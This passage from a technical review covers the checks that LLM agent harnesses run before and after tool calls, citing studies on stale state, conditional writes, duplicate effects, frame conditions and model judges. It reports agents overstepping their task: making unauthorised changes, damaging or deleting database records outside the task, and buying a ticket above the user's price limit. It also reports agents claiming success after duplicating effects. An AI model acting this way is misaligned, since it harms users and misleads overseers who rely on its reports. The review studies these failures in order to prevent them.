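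This method needs a plan and accurate lists of what each step requires and changes. Fikes and colleagues considered making a new plan after every action but rejected that as too inefficient. An LLM agent does roughly that, but it plans from the text in its context, so a new plan can rely on outdated information. Working backwards therefore suits workflows in which the harness fixes the order of the steps. When the model picks one action at a time, the harness has to derive the conditions from the action.

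### Deriving conditions from a single action

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that does this for coding agents. The team first studied how often such agents act on false assumptions, using 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, an open-source agent, on Python projects. Of 120,801 tool calls, 9,595 (8%) relied on a false assumption about the environment. More than 85% of these invalid calls were wrong about files and folders or about Python names. When the agent recovered, it took a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens to reach a working version of the call. In 30% of the cases that the team could follow, the agent never retried the call.

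StateMirror examines each action before it runs, in four stages. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's code imports `env` from a module that exports only `Env`. If the module is called `config`, the stages are as follows:

1. **Normalise.** Agents express actions as shell commands or as structured tool calls. StateMirror converts each action to a common record with the working folder, the arguments and any Python code. If a command runs a script, the record includes the script's code.
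2. **Extract.** StateMirror parses the code and lists the conditions it relies on, called predicates. The line `from config import env` gives `importable(config)` and `symbol_defined(config, env)`.
3. **Probe.** Read-only checks test each predicate. The module exists, so `importable(config)` is true. Its code neither defines `env` nor passes it on from another module, so `symbol_defined(config, env)` is false.
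4. **Report.** StateMirror returns a warning that names the false predicate, and the agent can correct the capital letter before running anything.

The arguments of a tool call can contain assumptions too. One agent called `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200` to search lines 100 to 1200, but the tool treats its second argument as a file name. StateMirror looked for a file called `100` and found none.

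StateMirror reports only violations that it can confirm. If a script computes a file name at runtime, StateMirror cannot determine which file to check, so it omits the predicate. If a probe is inconclusive, StateMirror allows the action and records the uncertainty. In effect, it treats predicates it cannot verify as true. This is reasonable for a coding agent in a container, where a wrong guess usually results in just an error message, but not before an irreversible step such as the `move` command in Gupta's case.

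An action can be reasonable even when a predicate checked before it is false. For example, a command may create the file it names, or an agent may run a test to find out which dependency is missing. When Shan and colleagues let StateMirror block actions, they therefore limited it to cases where the action lacked something it needed, such as a file it was about to read.

### Missed cases and false alarms

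Shan and colleagues tested StateMirror on 2,508 actions from failed runs of four coding agents, 1,401 of which human annotators had labelled invalid. StateMirror gave 1,075 warnings, of which 1,011 were correct, for a precision of 0.940. It found 72% of the invalid actions. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of those two figures, was 0.817, compared with 0.604 for Qwen3.7 Plus, the best of three LLM judges. The judges read a summary of the repository and could not run probes, so the result is weak evidence about how a model that can look at the files would do. StateMirror's checks took a median of 1.50 milliseconds, although 1% took more than a second. The judges' median times were between 14 and 18 seconds.

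F1 is a poor measure here because more than half of the test actions were invalid. A variant that flagged every action with an extractable predicate, without checking the environment, reached an F1 of 0.728, higher than every judge. But it flagged 90% of the valid actions, while StateMirror flagged 5.8%.

Even a 5.8% false alarm rate would be too high for a run with dozens of calls, but the valid actions in this test were unusually hard because the team collected candidates by searching the traces for signs of failure. Results were better in live SWE-agent runs on 385 tasks, where StateMirror checked 3,829 actions and gave 50 warnings. Of those 50 actions, 46 failed when they ran.

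In 288 of the 390 misses, the list of assumptions was incomplete because StateMirror had failed to extract the condition or to reconstruct a file that the action used. For example, it overlooked requirements hidden in command-line options and in the arguments of library calls. The probes caused only 13 misses. Anyone writing preconditions by hand will probably see the same pattern and benefit from spending more time on the list than on the probes.

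Many of the false alarms involved files that the action itself, or an earlier step, would create. If one command writes a file and then reads it, the file does not need to exist beforehand. The subtraction in the formula above handles this, both within a single command and between steps. Other false alarms came from text that only looked like file paths.

Following imports through two further levels of modules did not help StateMirror much, since it found 8 more invalid actions but raised 11 more false alarms. StateMirror also did less well on runs that eventually succeeded, where it found only 53% of the invalid calls. Many of the calls it missed depended on temporary files or on values that existed only while the program was running.

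To measure the benefit, Shan and colleagues took 475 runs of SWE-agent with the model Qwen3.8 and found 79 that contained an action StateMirror would block. They replayed each of the 79 up to that action, blocked it, and let the agent continue.

| Average per run | Warning only logged | Action blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent time | 739 s | 623 s (−15.8%) |
| Tokens | 805,000 | 710,000 (−11.8%) |
| Steps | 56.0 | 52.7 (−6.0%) |
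| Tasks resolved | 48 of 79 | 48 of 79 |

The savings apply only to the affected runs. If the other 396 took about as long, the time saved over all 475 would be between 2% and 3%. The unchanged number of resolved tasks is not surprising, because most of these mistakes cause obvious errors, which agents usually notice by themselves. The total could also stay the same if the block helped some runs succeed and made others fail. The time saved is enough to justify a check like this, but a team that wants more tasks to succeed needs preconditions for failures that produce no obvious error, and someone who knows the task has to write most of those.

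### The gap between checking and acting

A precondition can be true when the harness checks it and false by the time the action runs. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) fault. The classic case is a program that checks a file's permissions and then opens it by name, which lets an attacker swap the file in between. The gap is much longer in agents because the model generates text between reading a value and acting on it. The old value also stays in the model's context, and *CoAgent* (2026) points out that the agent goes on treating it as current even after something else has changed it.

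*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of these faults in LLM agents. In 56 of 66 banking, travel, chat and office tasks, one call reads something and a later call depends on it being unchanged. A fault could occur in each of these tasks, whether or not one did. An automatic detector that used GPT-4o to interpret the tool descriptions caught only a quarter of these cases. Merging the two calls into a single tool was more useful. In the chat tasks, it cut the average gap between the read and the later action from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer had to respond in between.

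Web pages are a particular problem because they change often. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 10 open-source browser agents on pages that changed while the model was deciding. In one case, the user asked for a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had read it. All 10 agents bought the ticket. Three of them coped with pop-ups that covered a button, because they selected the button itself and not a position on the screen, but that does not help when the button stays in place and the price changes.

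Their remedy records changes to the page while the model is deciding and checks the record just before the click. If it finds a relevant change, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They added it to one agent and ran 14 cases ten times each. It prevented every wrong action, whereas a warning in the prompt made no measurable difference. Each check added less than 0.05 seconds. They counted a cancelled action as a success even if the task remained unfinished. Harmless changes, such as a refreshed advert, can also cancel an action.

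A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click. To close it, Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept an action together with its precondition and carry it out only if the precondition still holds. Databases and many web services already offer something similar.

### Conditional writes

A *conditional write* is a request that includes its own precondition. The service tests the condition and makes the change as a single operation, so no other change can come in between. In HTTP, the protocol of the web, a service can label each version of a resource with a tag, the ETag. The client returns that tag in an `If-Match` header when it writes:

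```
GET /invoices/81
    200 OK
    ETag: "v17"

PUT /invoices/81
If-Match: "v17"
    412 Precondition Failed
```

In RFC 9110, the current HTTP standard, status 412 means the condition was false and the server did not make the change. In this example, someone edited the invoice after the agent read it. Without the header, the agent would have overwritten that edit. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014) calls this the "lost update" problem.

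Some services ignore `If-Match` and let the write go through even if the tag is wrong. Glenn Strauss explained on the HTTP working group's mailing list that a server might do this for a resource if it doesn't generate an ETag for it. A team can check by sending a write with a deliberately wrong tag to a test resource and seeing whether the server returns a 412.

After a 412 response, http.dev's *If-Match* advises the client to fetch the resource again, reapply the change to the current version and send it with the new tag. An agent should also consider whether the change still makes sense. If the harness only fetches the new tag and resends the old text, it overwrites the edit that the check was meant to protect.

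The harness should record the version number rather than take it from the model. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* reports a test with three small models in which a check that used the model's version number allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. A check that used the number recorded by the harness allowed none. Nearly all the unsafe writes came from Phi-4-mini, which gave the wrong version in 44% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number matched the version that another program had just created, so the check allowed the write. Larger models probably copy numbers more reliably, but recording the version in the harness takes almost no extra work.

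A version check also blocks the write when the change was harmless. The alternative is to put the actual conditions into the write. For an agent that releases a validated data snapshot, the database command might be:

```
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 42
  AND validation = 'PASSED'
  AND policy = 'ALLOWED'
  AND promoted = false;
```

If the command changes no rows, a condition was false. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) recommends judging such checks by two figures together: how many invalid writes they let through and how many valid ones they keep. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* provides a comparison of this kind, from a PostgreSQL database in which another program changed something just before each write:

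| Check | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked a write |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Version number tested in the write | 0% | 80% |
| Conditions tested in the write | 0% | 0% |

The separate check did no better than none because every change in the experiment happened between the check and the write. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe with the separate check, compared with up to 66% without it. A fresh check immediately before the write therefore prevents most accidents. The conditional write matters more when even a rare error would do serious harm, or when an attacker can choose when the change happens.

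Testing conditions protects only against the problems that somebody listed, even though it has the best results in the table. The same work tried five hazards outside the list, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it, and the conditions caught none of them. The version number caught the three that changed the same database row but missed the two that involved other tables. In one of those two, a new job started to use a file that the agent was about to delete. Adding a search for such jobs to the delete command still failed if another program was partway through registering one. The problem disappeared only when both programs had to take the same lock first. A version number is safer when the list of conditions may be incomplete, though it will block more valid writes.

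An agent's write can also depend on things it read elsewhere. Suppose one coding agent reads a function's definition and writes a call to it in another file, while a second agent changes the definition. The version of the file with the call has not changed, so a check on that file alone would pass. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, describe a system called STORM that compares the versions of all the files an agent has read and accepts a write only if

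version when read(g) = current version(g), for every file g that the agent has read.

If the write fails this test, STORM returns the current content of the target file, any changes to it, and a list of the other files that are out of date. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a benchmark of 16 Python libraries, agents using STORM passed an average of 82.5% of each library's tests. Agents that worked in separate copies and merged them afterwards passed 63.8%, and a single agent passed 66.4%. With two other models, STORM scored higher than agents working in separate copies but slightly lower than the single agent on this measure. STORM's agents also shared a workspace and left notes for one another in the code, so the version check may account for only part of the gain.

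When a check blocks a write, the information in the message affects what the agent does next. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, small models that were told only that the version had changed, and then saw a possibly outdated copy of the data, retried the unsafe write 48% of the time. When the message included the failed condition and the current value, they retried it 1.6% of the time.

Many actions have no conditional form. An email server, for instance, can't make sending a message depend on whether a price has changed. The harness can instead run the check itself and send the message immediately afterwards, without calling the model in between. It can also run the check after a person approves an action, since the facts may have changed while the request was waiting. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime designed to recheck all environment-dependent conditions when it sends an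 action, even if they held when the person saw the preview.

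## Writing the check after a step

Suppose an agent asks a billing service to charge a customer, and the call times out. The service may never have received the request, or it may have made the charge and lost the connection before it could answer. The agent sees the same timeout either way, but it should repeat the request only if there was no charge. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) calls such situations "observation-equivalent". Even a better model can't tell from the timeout whether the charge was made, so the harness has to check the customer's account.

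### Effect and response

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, separate two channels. The *effect channel* is the path by which a call changes the environment, and the *response channel* is the path by which the agent learns about the change. If a call takes the environment from state S to state S′ and returns the response r, they define the call as atomic when

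r ≡ (S → S′)

In other words, the response describes the change exactly. Agent frameworks usually assume this, but in real services the two channels can come apart in four ways:

| | Typical response | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | Error | The service has carried out the request, or is still working on it |
| Delayed visibility | Success | The change is real, but a read straight afterwards returns the old state |
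| Partial success | Often success | Only some of the intended changes took place |
| Conflict with a concurrent change | Error | Another program changed the data first, and the agent's write did not go through |

The main danger after a timeout or delayed visibility is that the agent repeats a step that has already worked, while after partial success it is that the agent moves on too early. For example, according to AWS's *sendMessageBatch* documentation, a call that puts up to ten messages in a queue can return HTTP status 200, the usual code for success, even when some of the messages fail, so an agent may well miss the failure.

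After a conflict, an agent should sometimes stop even though the postcondition is unmet. When the user wants an update only if nobody else has changed the record, stopping is correct, and Wang (2026) scores it that way in *Callability Is Not Operability*. Wang also tested responses that reported success for a change that was missing or failure for one that was in place. Letting agents query the actual state reduced incorrect final claims by an average of 27.8 percentage points across three models. The reduction was 48 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose claims were already cautious. A cautious claim avoids a false report but leaves the user unsure whether the change happened.

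### Complete conditions

One of the two tasks that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues use is to record an invoice. The agent has to update a row for the invoice, create a corresponding record, and set that record's status to RECORDED. The easiest postcondition to write is that the row exists. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues use a stricter one:

C(S′) = [row.exists] ∧ [row.invoice_id = a.invoice_id] ∧ [row.amount = a.amount]

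Here a is the agent's action, including its arguments. If the agent has to record invoice 81 for $1,200, the two conditions give these verdicts:

| State after the step | "The row exists" | Row, invoice number and amount |
|---|---|---|
| No row | Fails | Fails |
| Row without an amount | Holds | Fails |
| Row without an invoice number | Holds | Fails |
| Row for invoice 81 with $120 | Holds | Fails |
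| Correct row, but no corresponding record | Holds | Holds |
| Two correct rows | Holds | Holds |

The stricter condition catches every partial write to the row, but it still accepts the last two states because it doesn't check the record or the number of rows. The paper's condition for its other task, activating a customer and sending exactly one welcome message, has a similar gap because it checks only the customer's status and activation time. It helps to write a condition for each verb in the task. For the invoice, "create" and "set" would each have added a condition on the record.

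Existence checks are common in ready-made tools too. AWS's *instance-exists* command waits until a search for a virtual server returns at least one result. A server that is still starting up or is the wrong size would pass.

The expected values also need a reliable source. In the formula, `a.amount` comes from the agent's own call, so if the model misread $1,200 as $120 and the service stored $120, the condition still holds. To catch that mistake, the harness has to take the amount directly from the invoice, just as it had to look up Alex Turner's account number independently of the agent.

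A condition can also be too strict. The customer task sets the status to ACTIVE, but the paper's formula compares it with "activate". This is probably a slip, but code that followed it literally would return "fails" after every correct activation, and the agent would activate the customer again. Comparing amounts as text can also reject a correct result if one system stores "1200" and another "1,200.00". A simple test is to do the task correctly by hand and confirm that the check returns "holds". Running the check on each partial state in the table tests whether the condition is too loose.

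Someone who knows the task has to write these postconditions, as with most preconditions. Code can evaluate all the postconditions above, but one that applies to free text may need a model.

### When the answer comes too early

A probe can work correctly and still return an out-of-date answer. AWS's *Eventual consistency in the Amazon EC2 API* warns that a command sent immediately after a virtual server is created may return the error `InvalidInstanceID.NotFound`, even though the server exists. A pass/fail check would return "fails", and the agent would start a second server. The same error after a command to shut down a server does not show that the server has stopped, so the customer may still be paying for it.

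A positive answer can be out of date too. Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers, gives each condition on a resource the status True, False or Unknown. According to Kubernetes' *Condition*, each condition can also record which version of the settings it was based on. If the settings are at version 12 and the condition was based on version 9, its status is out of date. An agent that changes a setting and immediately reads "True" may be reading a result for the old setting, so the verdict should be "unknown".

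Li describes the delay with a lag λ: a read at time t shows only the effects that took place before t − λ. If a probe finds nothing before the lag has passed, the verdict should be "unknown". The lag can differ between two ways of reading the same data. In Li's simulated ticket service, a list of recent tickets is always current, while search is 120 seconds behind. Using the list avoids the wait, so it is worth looking for a current source before writing code to poll a slow one. One simulated social network offers no way to list posts, so a check after posting there would always return "unknown", and the effort is better spent on checks before the step.

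If every available source lags, or if the service does the work in the background, the harness has to poll. Smithy's *Waiters*, part of the documentation for Amazon's language for describing web services, specifies a procedure for this. Each read leads to success, failure or another try. By default, the wait before the k-th repeat is a random number of seconds between 2 and

min(120, 2ᵏ)

The growing waits avoid overloading the service. The caller must set a deadline, and in Smithy's worked example, a five-minute deadline allows 13 repeats. Smithy recommends counting a state as a failure only if the resource can't reach the desired state from there without someone's help. A check on a payment would therefore count "declined" as a failure but not "processing".

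A guard should differ from Smithy in one respect. Smithy's procedure ends in failure when the deadline passes or when a read returns an unexpected error. Neither shows that the step failed, so a guard should return "unknown" in both cases. With the `check` function from the first section, and without the random variation in the waits, polling could look like this:

```
def check_after(condition, answered_at, lag, deadline):
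    wait = 2                                  # seconds
    while True:
        read_at = now()
        verdict = check(condition)
        if verdict == HOLDS:
            return HOLDS
        if verdict == FAILS and read_at >= answered_at + lag:
            return FAILS
        if now() + wait > deadline:
            return UNKNOWN
        sleep(wait)
        wait = min(2 * wait, 120)
```

If the source is always current, `lag` is zero and one successful read is enough to decide the result. Otherwise, the deadline must come after the lag ends, or the function can never return "fails". If the service works in the background, `lag` must include the time that work takes. The function also assumes that a timed-out request is no longer in transit, which is false for a late commit.

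### An experiment with checks before retries

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper that checks the postcondition before it retries a call. They ran the customer and invoice tasks in a simulator with Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and injected faults with these probabilities:

| Fault level | Timeout | Delayed visibility | Partial success | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
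| Low | 5% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Medium | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| High | 35% | 25% | 15% | 10% |

The baseline agent's prompt told it to retry a failed call directly, without checking the state. The wrapper checked the state after any ambiguous response and retried at most once, and only if the effect was missing. Each agent did 25 runs per task and fault level, 300 in all, and both faced the same sequence of faults.

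| Task and fault level | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, baseline | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The "duplicates" columns give the share of runs repeating an effect that should have happened only once. The reductions in duplicates on the customer task at low and medium fault narrowly miss the usual 5% significance threshold (the paper reports p = 0.050 and 0.062), although the paper's summary calls the reduction significant in every setting. The only significant gain in success is on the customer task at high fault.

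The baseline is also weaker than an ordinary agent. Its prompt forbade checking and told it to leave out idempotency keys, whereas the wrapper attached them to its calls. The comparison therefore measures the harm of retrying blindly better than it measures the benefit of adding a check to an agent that can already check for itself.

A separate test compared three variants on the customer task at medium fault. It used a different configuration, so its figures can be compared only with one another.

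| Variant | Success | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if the effect is missing | about 72% | about 28% |

Most of the benefit came from the check, and adding a retry did not improve results further. It is unclear whether the retry made things worse, because even with 50 runs per variant, a gap of 8 points would be only about one standard error.

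Oddly, the variant that never retries still produced duplicates. Perhaps the wrapper reported a failure and the model then issued the call again by itself. The published algorithm would make this likely. With a limit of one retry, it returns "failure" when the verdict is unknown, and also after a retry, without reading the retry's response. The experiments may have used different code, but a harness should pass "unknown" on as "unknown", since a model that receives "failure" has good reason to try again.

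The two tests also seem to define success differently. In the three-variant test, success and duplicates add up to 100% in every row, which suggests that any duplicate counted as a failure. In the main experiment, the wrapper had 100% success and 20% duplicates at the high fault level, so at least some duplicates did not count as failures. The 100% may therefore include customers who received two welcome messages.

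A more serious gap is that the algorithm checks the postcondition only after an ambiguous response and accepts any response that reports success. If the service writes half the invoice and returns "success", the algorithm never runs the check meant to catch that error. If a step is important enough to have a guard, the harness should check its postcondition after every response.

The experiment covers one small model and two tasks in a simulator, with conditions that the team wrote by hand for those tasks. It is good evidence that checking before a retry can prevent duplicates, but the size of the effect will probably differ with real services and stronger models.

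### Exactly once, and nothing else

The invoice condition holds for two correct rows as easily as for one. It also holds if the right row was there before the agent started. Both problems go away if the harness counts matching items before and after the step and requires

count after − count before = 1

Professionally written checks can also omit a test for unwanted extra actions. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, examined the tests that two well-known benchmarks use to grade agents. One task in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, is to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker received two. The run still passed because the tests matched each new request to an expected share by its recipient, and both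 requests matched the same entry.

Adding a count fixed this. For the dinner task and a similar one about a song queue, the new assertions rejected all 6 runs with a duplicate and accepted all 6 correct runs. They also accepted all 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. But many writes don't need a count. In 11 of the 16 kinds of task Abrich examined, repeating the last call added nothing.

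The count should include effects that the agent later reversed. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even after a refund, because the customer was still charged twice. A check would find this duplicate in the list of charges but not in the final balance. The agent's own report is little help, since agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they duplicated an effect.

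One positive read is enough to show that a row exists, but a count of one can become two when a delayed write appears. When a condition depends on a count, `check_after` should wait for the lag to pass before returning either "holds" or "fails".

One of the 13 agent runs that passed the new assertions had also started playing music without being asked. Ruling this out requires a *frame condition*, which in program specification is a statement of what must stay the same. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents break such conditions in simulated email, calendar and ticket tasks. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also made a change the user had not authorised. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer about an outage might also comment on the linked internal ticket. Much of the total came from ambiguous requests, where any change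 before a clarifying question counted as unauthorised. On clear requests, the rate was 4.1%.

Unrequested changes may be even rarer when a task requires no changes. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that on tasks that only required finding information, one agent wrote something in 9 of 465 cases and another in 2 of 466.

A frame condition can work from the trace or from the environment. *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses the trace. It reduces each successful write to the tool, the action, the object and the changed fields, and then calculates

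extra writes = writes made − (authorised writes ∪ routine bookkeeping)

The condition holds if nothing is left. This check takes little work, and the harness can run it on any system because it already has the trace. But it detects only what the agent requested, so it misses indirect changes, such as those a build script makes. The formula also compares sets, which treat identical items as one, so the count is still necessary to catch a second copy of an authorised reply.

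Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, uses a program that copies the whole database before and after each run, matches the rows by their primary keys, and lists every difference outside the task. Some columns change on their own and would cause false alarms, so Khurdi replayed the same actions on fresh copies of the database to find them. Only timestamps differed. A check on the requested record alone would have missed the damage in one task involving service agreements attached to support cases, where a model damaged records outside the task in 12 of 16 runs and deleted a record in 9 of those.

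A full comparison is practical for a test database or a project folder. On a live system, it would also pick up other people's changes, so the harness should compare only the tables or folders that the step can affect. If the system records who made each change, the harness should also ignore changes made by other accounts.

The evidence for a frame condition also has to survive the step. WorkArena, the other benchmark that Abrich examined, has agents fill in forms in a web browser. A script in the page set a flag if the agent changed a field that the task didn't mention, but submitting the form loaded a new page, which erased the flag. When the grading program ran once after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. Abrich fixed this by storing the flag outside the page. For the same reason, a harness should keep its "before" copy and its counts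 where the agent's step can't reload or overwrite them.

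## Choosing whether code or a model evaluates the check

Suppose an agent has to email a customer to apologize and offer a $40 refund. Code can check that exactly one message went out, that it went to the right address, and that the text contains "$40". It can't easily check that the message offers the refund, because "we are unable to refund the $40" also contains "$40". A person or a model has to read the message to check that. Many conditions can be split this way, so it makes sense to choose between code and a model for each part.

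The table lists four ways to evaluate a condition, from the least to the most independent of the agent.

| Evaluator | Cost | What it misses | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the agent's prompt | A few tokens | Anything the agent is already wrong about | Preferences where a lapse does no harm |
| Second model reading the trace | One model call per check | Anything the trace omits or misreports | Meaning, tone, actions that are off the task |
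| Second model with its own access to the environment | Several model and tool calls | Places it doesn't look, and evidence it misreads | Conditions spread over several pages or files |
| Code that reads the state | Hours to write, usually milliseconds to run | Meaning, and anything nobody wrote down | Identifiers, amounts, counts, files |

Where code can decide the condition, it is usually the better choice, as StateMirror's lead over model judges suggests.

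### Constraints that exist only in the prompt

An instruction relies on the agent to notice its own mistake, which is probably why the extra prompt line in Kraishan's experiment didn't help.

Real agents still often rely on such instructions. Weng and colleagues found 5,017 constraints around the model calls of 40 open-source systems and sorted them by how strongly the program enforced them. About 22% appeared only in the prompt, 70.5% were checked by code, and 7.6% were capability-bound, meaning the program removed the ability to violate them. Some of the prompt-only constraints require things code can't test, such as careful reasoning. But 268 of them concerned the form of a reply, which code can always check. TradingAgents, a financial analysis system, prompts its model to pick at most eight indicators and use their exact names, but its code only checks that the reply contains a tool call.

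Counting missing checks is harder, because a missing check leaves no trace in the code. The LLM agent that drafted the expected constraints therefore saw a description of each call's purpose but never the code. The programs met 37% of the 2,699 expected constraints:

| Result | Share of expected constraints |
|---|---|
| Met | 37% |
| Covered only for some values or paths | 39% |
| Missing | 15% |
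| Contradicted by the code | 5% |
| Enforced at the wrong stage or too weakly | 4% |

Postconditions did worst, with 72% unmet, even though 97% of the postconditions that programs did have were in code. The code tended to check whether a reply parsed, and less often whether the proposed action was available. Only 114 (7%) of the 1,697 unmet constraints would have blocked or narrowed a path to a security problem.

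### A second model as the judge

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) used a model to judge postconditions on 104 tasks on live websites. The agent works through a list of subgoals, such as selecting a particular park on a theme-park company's site. After the agent's attempts at a subgoal, the judge receives the subgoal, the action history and a text version of the current page, and answers yes or no to whether the subgoal has been met. If the subgoal keeps failing, the agent can replan once. In the main experiment, the small model GPT-5 nano was both agent and judge.

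The agent was better at planning than at carrying out its plans. When it wrote plans in PDDL, a formal planning language with explicit preconditions and effects, they exactly matched 67.7% of the steps in human plans, compared with 60.6% for plans in ordinary English. The PDDL plans also had about half as many extra steps. But even with a human-written plan, the agent completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of tasks. Replanning after a failure helped substantially, although the new plans matched the human ones less closely.

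These figures depend on the judge, which also decided whether each task had succeeded. When Aghzal and colleagues reviewed 50 of its postcondition verdicts, they agreed with 41 (82%). With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 90%. The human plans had three subgoals on average, so if errors are independent, an 82% accurate judge would get all three right in about 55% of tasks. The team did not report how many of the nine errors were false alarms, which cause unnecessary replanning, and how many were missed failures, which let the agent continue from the wrong page.

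Code could have detected many of the agent's failures without a model. About 34% of its actions changed nothing on the page, which code can detect by comparing the page before and after each action. Another 17% took place outside the website it was supposed to use, which code can detect by comparing web addresses. In the theme-park task, the tool for selecting the park returned an error three times, which was enough to show that the subgoal had failed. A model is more useful when every call works but the result is wrong. One agent had to filter for the "Safety department" but clicked a button labelled "Safety", which opened a page about the company's safety practices.

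A judge that reads the agent's explanations may adopt the agent's mistaken belief. The verifier in *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) therefore receives the task, the screenshots and a list of actions, but not the agent's reasoning or plan. *OS-Themis* (2026) shows its verifier the reasoning but tells it not to treat that as proof, and to answer "uncertain" when the images are ambiguous. Withholding the reasoning is probably safer, since the other approach depends on the judge following an instruction in its prompt. The "uncertain" answer is worth including in either case, so that the judge can return "unknown".

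A judge with its own access can also find evidence that the agent never displayed. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a probe agent collects its own screenshots for each criterion. Probing takes more work than reading the trace, and the probe's clicks could change something, so it should have a read-only account where possible. If the probe finds no evidence, *VeriCUA* has the judge decide from the original agent's latest screenshots. A guard should return "unknown" then, because those screenshots show only what the original agent chose to look at.

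### Letting code decide what counts as a fact

Code can also control which tool results the agent relies on. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, describe a harness that keeps a store of trusted facts, each with a key, a value and a type. The store begins with facts from the user's request, such as `location: New York`. Each tool t has a contract {Pₜ} t {Qₜ}, and a call proceeds as follows:

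1. The model describes the information it needs, and a search returns up to ten candidate tools in order of relevance.
2. The harness removes every tool whose precondition Pₜ does not hold in the current store S.
3. It runs one of the remaining tools, which returns a result r.
4. It tests the postcondition Qₜ on S and r. If Qₜ holds, the result enters the store and the model's context. Otherwise, the harness discards the result and tries another tool.

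Step 4 amounts to

S′ = Updateₜ(S, r) if Qₜ(S, r) holds, and S′ = S otherwise.

Liu and colleagues tested this on ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 web services, and on three parts of MCP-Universe, where agents use live services. With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed 85.5%, 93.0% and 91.8% of tasks in ToolBench's three groups, each about three percentage points more than ToolChain*, the best alternative. On MCP-Universe it averaged 57.0%, against 51.5% for ToolChain* and 36.0% for ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls. There, ToolGate completed only two more tasks than ToolChain* out of 33 in repository management, and two more out of 40 in financial analysis.

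Removing the checks made a larger difference. The table gives average success on MCP-Universe.

| Version | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 57.0% | 38.0% |
| No precondition check | 52.5% | 34.5% |
| No postcondition check | 46.2% | 30.9% |
| Neither check | 37.6% | 27.2% |

The postcondition matters more, perhaps because a bad call often causes an error anyway, while an empty or irrelevant result looks normal. Together the checks rejected 29.4% of calls, 17.6% before the tool ran and 11.8% afterwards. The most common reasons were invented values, such as a file identifier that didn't exist (8.4%), and empty results (6.3%). The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper's conclusion describes a different project, a test of when models should refuse to use tools.

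ToolGate's postconditions test the tool's reply and never query the environment, so they would accept a wrong number of the right type, or a "success" message for a write that never happened. They can also reject good results. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about the weather in New York and a tool returns 72 degrees and sunny. The contract also requires a humidity value, so the harness discards the answer and calls a second tool, which returns the same weather plus the humidity. An empty list can also be a correct answer, such as when a user asks which invoices are overdue and none are.

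For a weather report, such a false alarm leads to one extra call. If the check wrongly rejects a payment tool's reply, trying another tool could charge the customer twice. This design therefore suits lookups, but a step that writes something still needs a probe of the environment.

### Turning a written policy into code

Companies usually have written rules for what an agent may do, and a model can help translate these into code. Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, do this for a voice assistant in a car. One rule in its policy is that when the air conditioning goes on, the assistant must close any window that is more than 20% open. A model translates the rule once, into four parts:

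| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Trigger | `set_air_conditioning` |
| Probe | `get_vehicle_window_positions` |
| Condition | Any `window_*_position` above 20 |
| Required action | `open_close_window(<item>, 0)` |

Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's 100%, and the rear windows 0% and 10%. The assistant drafts a single action, turning on the air conditioning. Before anything runs, the harness finds two windows more than 20% open and returns the draft with the two calls that would close them.

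The harness evaluates the condition on a *projected state*, an estimate of the car's state after the drafted actions. If the draft also opens all the windows to 50%, the projected state has four windows above the limit, and the harness requests that all four be closed. A check of the current positions would have missed the rear windows. If the harness can't predict an action's effect, it marks the affected values as unknown.

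A further 25 code checks test, for example, whether an identifier in a call appeared in an earlier tool result. A model critic may confirm or discard the uncertain findings from these checks. It can't add findings or overrule definite ones, so a bad answer from the critic can at worst wrongly discard or confirm an uncertain finding.

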